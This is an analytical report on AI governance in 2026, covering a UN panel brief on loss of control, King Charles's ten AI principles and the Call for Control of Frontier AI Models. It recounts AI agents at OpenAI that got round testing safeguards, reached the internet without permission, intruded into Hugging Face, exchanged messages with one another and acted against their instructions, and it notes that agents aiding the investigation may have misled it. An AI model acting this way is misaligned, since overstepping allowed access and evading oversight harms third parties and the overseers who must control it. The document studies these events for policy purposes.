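Executives had already been warning about AI for months. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a June essay on policy, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology.

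Demis Hassabis made the most specific proposal on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Semafor reports that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body for AI. Developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown. The proposal would have missed the intrusion because OpenAI never planned to launch the main model involved. Checks that begin shortly before launch cannot catch incidents during training and internal testing.

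On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part, employees of AI labs issued the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in September, resigning and warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. That sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch, though it does not make his forecast right.

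Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

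Some of the alarm reached the public second-hand. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, VandeHei (2026) wrote in Axios's *Behind the Curtain* that the chances of worst-case scenarios would "explode" without action, probably early in 2027. He attributed this view to almost everyone he had spoken to privately who understood AI. Readers cannot check who those people were or what evidence they had.

### What the scientific panels concluded

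Scientists had described much of the danger before July. When Yoshua Bengio was asked in New Delhi what had changed in the year before the International AI Safety Report 2026, he pointed to autonomous agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), these agents could work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduced human oversight. OpenAI's agents did all three five months later.

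Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 members appointed by the General Assembly. The panel said in a preliminary report on 1 July that science could offer no assurance that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. At that time, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known how its agents had behaved. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, summed up the panel's findings for reporters in New York, saying that "control is not guaranteed" (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)).

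The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then made the Hugging Face intrusion the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. By the brief's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous system once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. An agent that people fail to constrain for a week might therefore qualify even if they eventually stop it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer in a real system.

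The brief's main argument is about two kinds of failure. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes it at length. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and its developers can often fix that by making it more competent. But if a capable system steadily pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal. The panel places the July incident in the second group. If the panel is right, companies cannot count on their models becoming easier to control as they improve.

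The panel's brief makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. The press release says that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* put this more strongly, saying that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a corporate matter. The panel based its account of the incident on the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, so an official who cites the company reports, the METR investigation and the UN brief is citing one body of evidence, most of it from OpenAI's own records.

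### Evidence that AI is improving AI

Warnings about recursive self-improvement rely even more on what companies say about themselves. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that AI models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, put the company's own figure at over 80% of merged code for May. In September Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

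Independent evidence is thinner and suggests that agents have weak judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who supplied the questions rejected both results. The Hugging Face investigation became a similar test. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read in the time available, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that the investigators thought a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

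Both results are consistent with AI doing much of the labour of research while people still choose the questions and judge the answers, which falls short of recursive self-improvement. AISI, which tests the models itself, nevertheless told the British prime minister that recursive self-improvement had come much closer. Even the more limited role matters for control, because a company that gives agents more of its research must also give them more access to its research systems. OpenAI's agents were in its research systems when they began exchanging messages.

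### Was the alarm overstated or self-serving?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the wrong party. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They say that calling this "loss of control" shifts the blame from the company to the model and makes the model look impressively powerful. They would rather hold companies liable for harm, which doesn't depend on a theory about catastrophic risk.

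The panel's critics also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions. A language model produces text that is plausible given its training and input, so a passage that reads like guilt or excitement may reflect neither. The panel said it used words such as "cheat" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but its critics think it forgot this when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the sake of the group.

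Their account of OpenAI's negligence is persuasive, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company's own report. Their claim that this was not a case of misalignment is less convincing, because the agents acted against their instructions, whatever was happening inside them. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be at fault for releasing a poorly aligned system into a poorly guarded network. Liability would give companies a reason to take more care, but courts act after the harm, and someone would still have to establish what the agents had done. The panel's brief raises further problems, such as what counts as reasonable care and who pays when losses are too large for one firm.

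Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account from Hugging Face, the victim, played down the incident more mildly. He told Fortune in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking. The reasoning published in August contradicts Fortune's conclusion but not Carreira's statement, because the investigators did not find malice either.

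Other sceptics look at who benefits from the warnings. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement", and Hindustan Times complained that AI companies routinely call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through. OpenAI did pause some training after the intrusion and held back its largest planned training run, at what it describes as a significant cost. It resumed that run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). VandeHei writes that most major labs would accept a regulator if it also bound their rivals. Both a cautious company and one that wants to hold back its competitors would have good reason to ask for that, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the request.

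Executives' motives matter less when someone else can confirm their claims. Hugging Face had no interest in overstating the abilities of OpenAI's models, and it reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. No outside party has confirmed Anthropic's claim about the share of research that Claude leads, so officials have much less reason to base policy on it.

### From warning to government statement

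The table sets the main warnings of 2026 beside the statements of heads of state, governments and the UN secretary-general.

| Date (2026) | Companies and scientists | Governments, heads of state and the UN secretary-general |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Bengio describes the risks of autonomous agents | Guterres asks for "less hype, less fear" |
| 1 July | UN panel's preliminary report | Guterres tells governments: "Do not wait" |
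| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its agents' part in the intrusion | – |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | – |
| 26 August | Reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood researchers | – |
| 12 September | Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" | – |
| 17 September | – | King Charles asks for "sufficient means of control" |
| 21 September | UN panel's brief on loss of control | Call for Control; Guterres welcomes the Call and the brief |
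| 9 November | – | Paris Call |
| 30 November | – | Burnham proposes four guardrails |

The order of events rules out some explanations. The intrusion cannot have prompted Hassabis's proposal or the panel's July report, because neither he nor the panel could have read about it yet. Guterres had also changed his tone by 1 July, although he was then asking for shared rules in general and said little about loss of control. The panel's brief probably did not shape the Call for Control either. Both appeared on the same day, and the organisers must have agreed the text with its 22 signatories beforehand, though some of them may have seen a draft of the brief.

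The Call's wording is better evidence of influence than its date. The Call refers to recent incidents and repeats a warning about pace that it attributes to scientists and executives, so the industry's alarm did influence the text. It is less clear whether that alarm influenced the King. He spoke five days after Amodei's essay appeared, to an audience that included AI executives, but the palace had planned the event in advance, and he did not credit the essay. Both men may have been reacting to the same events that summer.

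Company leaders also had direct access to officials. Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council the week the Call appeared. WAM reported that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI labs to engage with the UN panel, which gives the companies a recognised way to inform the next assessment. Officials may also have influenced the companies. Executives who expect regulation have a reason to call for the version they prefer, and by September members of Congress had questioned OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders had written a bill to "ban superintelligence".

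The warnings did not persuade every government. President Trump continued to oppose regulation, although OpenAI, Anthropic and the agents in question were all American. The summer's events gave leaders who already wanted more control over AI a documented case to cite, and those who chose to use it signed the Call.

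## What did King Charles's meetings with AI companies produce?

King Charles met AI companies twice in the autumn of 2026, and the meetings produced a document of ten principles. The companies helped write it, but none signed it. The document created no legal duty and no body to check compliance.

King Charles sent a recorded message to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, in which he compared AI with the discovery of fire and the splitting of the atom. Fox News' *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk* (2023) reports that he hoped AI would help doctors treat cancer and heart disease, and that he asked the world's leading nations to tackle its risks with "urgency, unity and collective strength". By 2026 he was raising much the same worry with companies.

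In November 2025 the King presented an engineering prize at St James's Palace to seven pioneers of machine learning, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to LBC's *King discusses AI risks with Nvidia founder and top scientists*, he told Huang "I need to talk to you" and handed him a copy of the Bletchley message. According to The Next Web, Huang and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both attended a royal banquet at Windsor that September, and Huang met the King again in Washington in April 2026.

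### The discussion at Dumfries House

Politico revealed the plan for a meeting in early September, before the palace announced it. The King was to bring together about 30 senior figures from the AI industry, with ministers also invited. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that has run off-the-record discussions of international affairs for decades, organised the event.

The table lists guests named in news reports of the two gatherings. Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei of Anthropic is among them. The National names Anthropic's two representatives, and NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) reports that the palace confirmed China's presence in September but gave no details.

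| | Dumfries House, 17 September | Buckingham Palace, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Representatives, without Huang |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chairman | Demis Hassabis |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer | George Osborne, head of OpenAI for Countries |
| Anthropic | Tino Cuellar, head of global affairs | Liam Booth-Smith, regional policy leader |
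| British government | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Andy Burnham, prime minister |
| Others | Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI; China (no names given) | Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm; Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web |

According to the Associated Press report in The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026), the King wanted his guests to discuss how people could gain from AI while putting safety first, and how countries could reach agreement on this. He also asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI development, which was the request they eventually met.

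Reports of King Charles's best-known sentence differ by one word. The Associated Press has "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control", while LBC, which prints a long extract from the speech, omits "then". "Then" ties the question more closely to his warning about AI "falling into the wrong hands", which slightly favours the narrower reading that he wanted safeguards against misuse. *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) changes the meaning more. It opens with the words "we need sufficient means of control" and leaves out "Surely" and the question mark, which turns the question into a demand.

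Before the meeting, a royal official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views and wanted only to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". In his speech, however, he called AI's development "deeply concerning", said it was urgent to consider its existential dangers, and recommended to his guests a philosophy of harmony with nature from a book he had co-written. He kept some distance by putting his main point as a question and attributing the warnings to "those who have created these technologies". He also named no company or country and took no side on whether the industry should slow down, the issue that most divided it. The official's briefing was therefore accurate only if "views" meant positions on disputed policy.

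### Huang's objection

Huang spoke after the King. He had already criticised Amodei's call for a slowdown, published in an essay five days earlier. He now argued that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and testing it before release. If a product is not safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering". He also told the BBC at the event that developers needed "more rigorous" testing and security.

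This argument has some merit, because the company that builds a model knows the most about its faults and can delay a launch without anyone's permission. But it doesn't fit the events of that summer well. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so holding back a product would not have prevented it. A company that delays alone also risks losing customers to a less careful rival, which is a reason for companies to coordinate. Huang also has a commercial interest, because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

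He soon accepted that there might be a limit. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a reposted article, quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein a few days later that if labs cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Individual responsibility seems unlikely to achieve that. A company that wrongly believed its models were safe would see no reason to close, so the order would have to come from outside.

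### Eleven weeks of confidential drafting

The guests left Dumfries House without a text, and the Ditchley Foundation then held confidential discussions until December. Constantin (2026) writes in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley developed the text in talks with participants, including people from government, universities, charities and the companies. Ditchley had done similar work before the Bletchley summit, when it arranged a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers.

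LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* quotes the King as saying there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" in the talks. The longer version of his remarks in Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, indicates that he had heard this from others. The quoted remarks do not specify what the participants disagreed about. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell which passages the companies weakened and which they accepted reluctantly.

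Ditchley published the principles on 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on them. He spoke more directly than in September. According to Head Topics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*, he said the issue had become "even more acute" and called for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles, because "we have little time to lose". He was also more confident about the outcome. In September he had spoken of people who feared losing control of their destiny, but at the reception he said, according to Khaleej Times, that "the future, ultimately, will remain ours to shape".

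### What the principles contain

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headline principles. The table gives them in order, with the last two slightly shortened, and shows which of the four aims of control each comes closest to serving.

| Principle | Closest aim of control |
|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | None |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Limits on pace, if any |
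| AI must serve human beings and the environment | Human direction, loosely |
| Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable | Public authority over companies |
| Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate | Human direction |
| The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital | None (it defines their scope) |
| AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | Human direction and prevention of misuse |
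| The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly | None |
| AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work | None |
| AI can and should expand the benefits of education | None |

Half of the principles relate to control in some way. The others praise AI, define the document's scope, or concern who gains from the technology. The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), about heading off "existential risks", therefore describes only part of the document. The text also reflects the King's own concerns. The third principle mentions the environment alongside human beings, and *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), an account from the King's charity, says the principles recognise the importance of drawing on the wisdom of the natural world.

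Under the headlines are what Politico calls "practical implications", and these are more specific.

**Prudence at the frontier** is the principle closest to the dispute over pace, but people on either side could accept its headline. Huang could cite a company that holds back an unsafe product as an example of prudence, and Amodei could cite a coordinated slowdown. The word "prudence" does not specify which test result should stop a training run, or who should check that it stopped. The document also calls for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The governments that met in Paris and New Delhi had not gone that far in their declarations. Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, went further still, saying developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". A company that took this literally would stop training whenever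 its safety work fell behind.

**Human accountability.** The Associated Press summarised the fifth principle as requiring that humans always be in control, but the principle's headline refers to accountability, which is different. A hospital can hold a manager accountable for an automated system that nobody in the building knows how to correct. The detail beneath the headline is stronger, according to Freedom Bunker: a human must make any decision to kill or convict a person, or to withhold care or freedom, and a ceremonial sign-off is not enough. Thesis9, relying on Politico, adds that people affected by the gravest decisions involving AI, in fields such as health and justice, should be able to appeal to a human. An appeal is a weaker protection because a person looks at the case only after the system has affected the result.

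The passage on ceremonial sign-offs addresses a weakness in many promises of human control. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, without the time or information to reject any of them, adds little more than a signature. To detect this, an inspector would need to know how often officials overrule the system and how long they spend on each case, and someone would have to require organisations to keep those records. Many of the decisions on the list are also made by armies, courts and health services, which the companies cannot bind.

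**Red lines.** Freedom Bunker reports that the document names three matters on which red lines should require international agreement: bioweapons, AI that replicates itself autonomously, and attacks on critical systems. The first is mainly a misuse problem, the second is mainly a loss-of-control problem, and the third could be either. These are the most concrete limits in the document, but it leaves them to governments. An AI company could promise to respect all three immediately, without waiting for states to agree. "Critical systems" also needs a definition, because it is not obvious that a site such as Hugging Face would count as one.

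The drafters also wanted those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held to account. The National quotes a related sentence: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model, so developers would share responsibility with their customers. That responsibility would depend on which harms count as foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the July intrusion, which suggests that the company could have foreseen at least some of the danger. Other firms may find it easier to argue that they could not have foreseen what a new model did.

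Another line, "technical power confers no right to govern", supports public authority over the companies. They could easily accept it, since none of them openly claims such a right, but a minister could still quote it to a company that resists inspection. Thesis9 also mentions passages on data centres and on protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI. Data centres may prove politically unsustainable if developers build them without involving local communities or damage the environment.

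### Whether the companies signed

Reports disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls the companies "signatories" and refers to a signing, citing the BBC, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* and the BBC report relayed by Antena 3 use the weaker word "agreed". Politis' *Machina Carta*, from Cyprus, states that nobody signed a formal document, as does Freedom Bunker. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories.

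Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies' part in drafting the principles, and their attendance at the reception, showed voluntary support. Ditchley likewise describes the guests as people who contributed to the principles. Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, said "we welcome" the principles, and Hassabis praised them at the palace, but none of the companies signed them.

Thesis9 argues that the principles are useful because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them back at a company that breaks them. Quoting them works best against a company that has made a promise. A firm that attended a reception can reply that it supported the general direction of the text without committing to every line. That reply is harder for the companies that signed the Paris Call in November.

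### Was the palace the right place for this?

Supporters of such meetings point first to the King's ability to bring AI companies together. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that this comes partly from the glamour of royalty, and partly from Britain being an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China. Chinese guests attended in September, which gives this some support, though it is not clear who they were or whether they helped with the drafting. But Britain is less neutral than Rogoyski suggests. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a global agreement on AI under British leadership, and he attended the reception four days after setting out that aim.

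A stronger argument for the meetings is the access they gave to executives. The Next Web pointed out before the first meeting that executives who ignore most invitations accept one from the King, and that Britain's formal channels were working poorly. A trade dispute had suspended a technology deal with the United States, and Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for AI, had just taken a job at Anthropic. Private talks also let people try out ideas before committing to them. Hassabis, for example, had proposed a standards body in July and needed somewhere to test the idea on rivals and ministers.

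But privacy also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies asked for. The Next Web observed that the difference between convening and lobbying depends on what people say in the room. If companies help to draft the principles that others will use to judge them, they have reason to prefer vague words such as "prudence" and "proportionate" to specific thresholds and penalties. The Times nicknamed the document the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. Thesis9 finds the comparison weak, because Magna Carta had real consequences for those who agreed to it. Barons also imposed that charter on a reluctant king, whereas the companies helped to write their own limits.

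The final text includes passages on ceremonial sign-offs and the right to govern that an industry lobbyist working alone would be unlikely to have volunteered, which suggests that the companies did not control every line. But it required no immediate change from any company. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice, which for him means settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change, and being equipped to intervene when things go wrong. The King also asked for faster implementation, but nobody set a date for it. In the same week, a White House task force gave companies deadlines for a separate set of commitments.

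Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and how people want to live with the technology. Ditchley had left one of those questions open, saying the principles could not settle AI's "ultimate form". Hassabis answered it at the palace, saying developers should build AI as a tool and not as a fully autonomous or conscious entity. If the drafters had adopted his answer, they would have ruled out some research that a company might want to do.

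Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But after the recent cyberattacks, he told the BBC, AI companies could not go on acting as though they decide what happens. He also blamed governments for responding to AI developers' warnings by offering them tax breaks and sites for data centres. His criticism applies more to the wider policy than to the King, who lacks the regulatory power held by the elected ministers who attended both meetings.

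The secrecy would be fairly easy to reduce. The Bletchley roundtables were also closed, but the British government published summaries, and the public learned from them that participants had discussed a pause. Ditchley could publish a similar account of its autumn talks, listing the proposals participants considered and rejected without saying who made them. Readers could then see whether anyone had proposed a firmer rule than prudence and whether the group had rejected it.

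## What does the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ask for?

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN Headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. In the text, which is about 240 words long, 22 political leaders ask AI companies to test their models and let outsiders evaluate them. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international institution.

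Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns that people at AI companies had raised about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews. One sentence of the Call also draws on the industry's warnings.

### What the leaders say has gone wrong

The leaders spend two sentences on AI's promise, then write that the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The "if" implies that good management would be enough, and they never suggest that some models are too dangerous to build.

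The leaders offer two pieces of evidence. One is their claim that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. At Bletchley, governments had written only about potential harm. The leaders name no company. The breach of Hugging Face fits their description, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta and Anthropic had both disclosed intrusions by their own models during testing.

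The other piece of evidence is a warning about pace from scientists and executives, which the leaders report without endorsing. They do not ask for a slowdown. Støre was firmer in the press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which quotes him as saying that work on the most advanced models must proceed at a speed that lets people keep control of it. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes a Norwegian version of Stubb's statement, in which he names three options (competing, cooperating or slowing development) and chooses cooperation. The Finnish version has "withdraw" instead of slowing down. If the two hosts differed over pace, that would help explain why they left it out of the requests.

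### The rule on human control

The Call's strongest demand is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This applies to all AI, although the title mentions only frontier models.

The leaders do not define the three terms. On a natural reading, direction means setting the task, oversight means knowing what the system is doing, and control means being able to correct or stop it. An operator can have one without another. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not understand what they were doing.

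The word "remain" implies that people control AI now, yet earlier in the text the same leaders describe systems that got past their safeguards. The leaders also do not specify which humans should be in charge. Finland's press release states a more demanding aim, to keep the most advanced models under the control of humanity. A model that obeys only its developer's chief executive is under human control but would hardly meet that aim.

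The next sentence requires people to develop and use AI in line with international law. International law already binds states, so this adds no new duty, but it is the closest the leaders come to mentioning military uses of AI. Neither sentence makes anyone responsible for meeting its requirement or sets a deadline.

### The three requests

Before making their requests, the leaders "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on managing risk, but they don't name any. The Straits Times mentions three company initiatives from the preceding week: a draft code of conduct from Microsoft, a partnership between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, and safety proposals that OpenAI published on the day of the Call.

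The table shows how the strength of the wording varies with the addressee.

| Addressee | Verb | Object | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | "develop" | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation | Demand, without a penalty |
| Governments and regional organisations | "further develop and coordinate", "strengthen", "ensure" | Common standards, transparency, and access to expertise in all regions | Demand, without a deadline |
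| UN member states | "build on" | Existing international mechanisms | Demand, but the mechanisms are unnamed |
| UN member states | "explore creating" | An international institution | Invitation to study |

The word "mandatory" is odd here because the leaders address this request to companies, and testing is part of the protocols that companies are to develop. Taken literally, the request would have companies impose the testing on themselves. The request to governments does not mention passing a law. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". They may well have meant that, but they did not ask anyone with the power to bind companies to use it.

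Independent evaluation means testing by people who do not answer to the developer. The leaders want evaluators to be "qualified" and to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but a company could dispute what counts as qualified or sufficient. After the July intrusion, for example, OpenAI gave outside investigators six days, and they might disagree with the company about whether that was sufficient. Finland's press release also mentions independent auditing, which could include checking whether a company follows its own protocol.

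Mandatory testing before deployment would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. Hassabis's proposal for checks before launch would have missed it too. Tests of dangerous abilities need strong containment, which the leaders don't ask for. But they do call for protocols "including" testing and evaluation, so a company could add rules for training and internal use without departing from the text.

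The request for incident reporting suits the events of July better. Incident reporting means that a developer tells an authority, other developers or the public about a serious failure or an unauthorised action by an AI system. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, and an office that received reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner. But the leaders ask governments to share reports with one another without asking companies to submit any, so governments could share only the incidents they already knew about. The leaders also do not define a "serious" incident, so a company that saw agents reach the internet without permission, as OpenAI's staff did in May, could decide that the incident was not serious.

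The same request covers access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. At the New Delhi summit, governments also wanted wider access, but mostly to AI itself. In the Call, the leaders want countries such as Kenya, whose president signed it, to have people who can judge whether a foreign model is safe. The Call is one of the few official texts that treat access and control as parts of the same task.

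In its most ambitious but most weakly worded request, the Call asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement rather than taking its word for it. The institution might enable this only by supplying methods and training inspectors, leaving the inspections to others. According to Anews, Støre compared the institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Call does not make that comparison.

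News reports often made this request sound firmer than it is. cash.ch describes an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) describes a global regulator under the UN. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster for which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen write, published a summary saying the body would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, models cross the thresholds, and states then meet to discuss them. Summoning an offending government would require far more authority than arranging a meeting.

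### Who signed, and when

Finland counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories on launch day. Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. One leader signed for each of the other 19 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates.

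Other totals soon appeared. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Stanciuc probably subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names and counted Finland twice, though a country could have joined overnight. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gives 22 countries, presumably one for each name. The Straits Times calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, although its own list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates.

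The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) had not signed at launch, nor had Japan or India. Most of the governments with direct legal authority over leading AI companies were therefore missing. As Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes, the published text does not explain why the United States and China did not sign. Britain wanted to develop safety standards through the G20 instead, according to ChannelNews.

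ChannelNews also reported on 24 September that France had not yet signed, and suggested that France might prefer to launch its own text. President Macron launched one, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Because the two calls have similar names, a list of signatories that includes France may be for the Paris Call, or it may date from after 24 September.

The Call remains open for endorsement, but the list that Finland's president published includes only the launch signatories, so it does not show who joined later. The highest figure in news reports, 31 countries, is the number that took part in a meeting in October. Romania took part but was not a launch signatory, and its participation does not mean it has signed since.

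### The Call at the United Nations

The leaders want UN members to build on existing mechanisms. Two obvious candidates are the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its brief on loss of control on the same day as the Call, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Dialogue is open to all member states, and the Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare policies, but it has no power to set standards or check compliance. Building on it would mean giving it new powers or setting up another body beside it. China founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization on 29 July, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

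Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call immediately, but accounts of his statement differ. WAM reports that he urged member states to explore the institution, which would make the proposal his own. Sada El-Balad reports only that he welcomed the invitation to study one. The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots, according to Aguirre. None of the Call's three requests covers either subject. According to Finland's press release, he also ranks uncontrolled AI with the climate and inequality crises as an existential risk to humanity. He can promote an institution, but member states would have to create it, and he is about to leave office.

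The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, at France's initiative. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Aguirre, the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

ChannelNews quotes three proposals from Amodei. First, he wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Second, he proposed evaluation and verification systems that keep up with AI development, so that states can check what frontier models can do and whether others are keeping their commitments. Third, he proposed global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, along with a system for reporting incidents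 that affect global security.

Much of this overlaps with the Call, and Amodei was more specific about which incidents matter. Starting with bioweapons also makes political sense, because a government can accept such a ban without accepting a general authority over AI. But in the passage that ChannelNews quotes, he doesn't propose a new institution, and he doesn't repeat the request for a slower pace that he made in his essay 11 days earlier.

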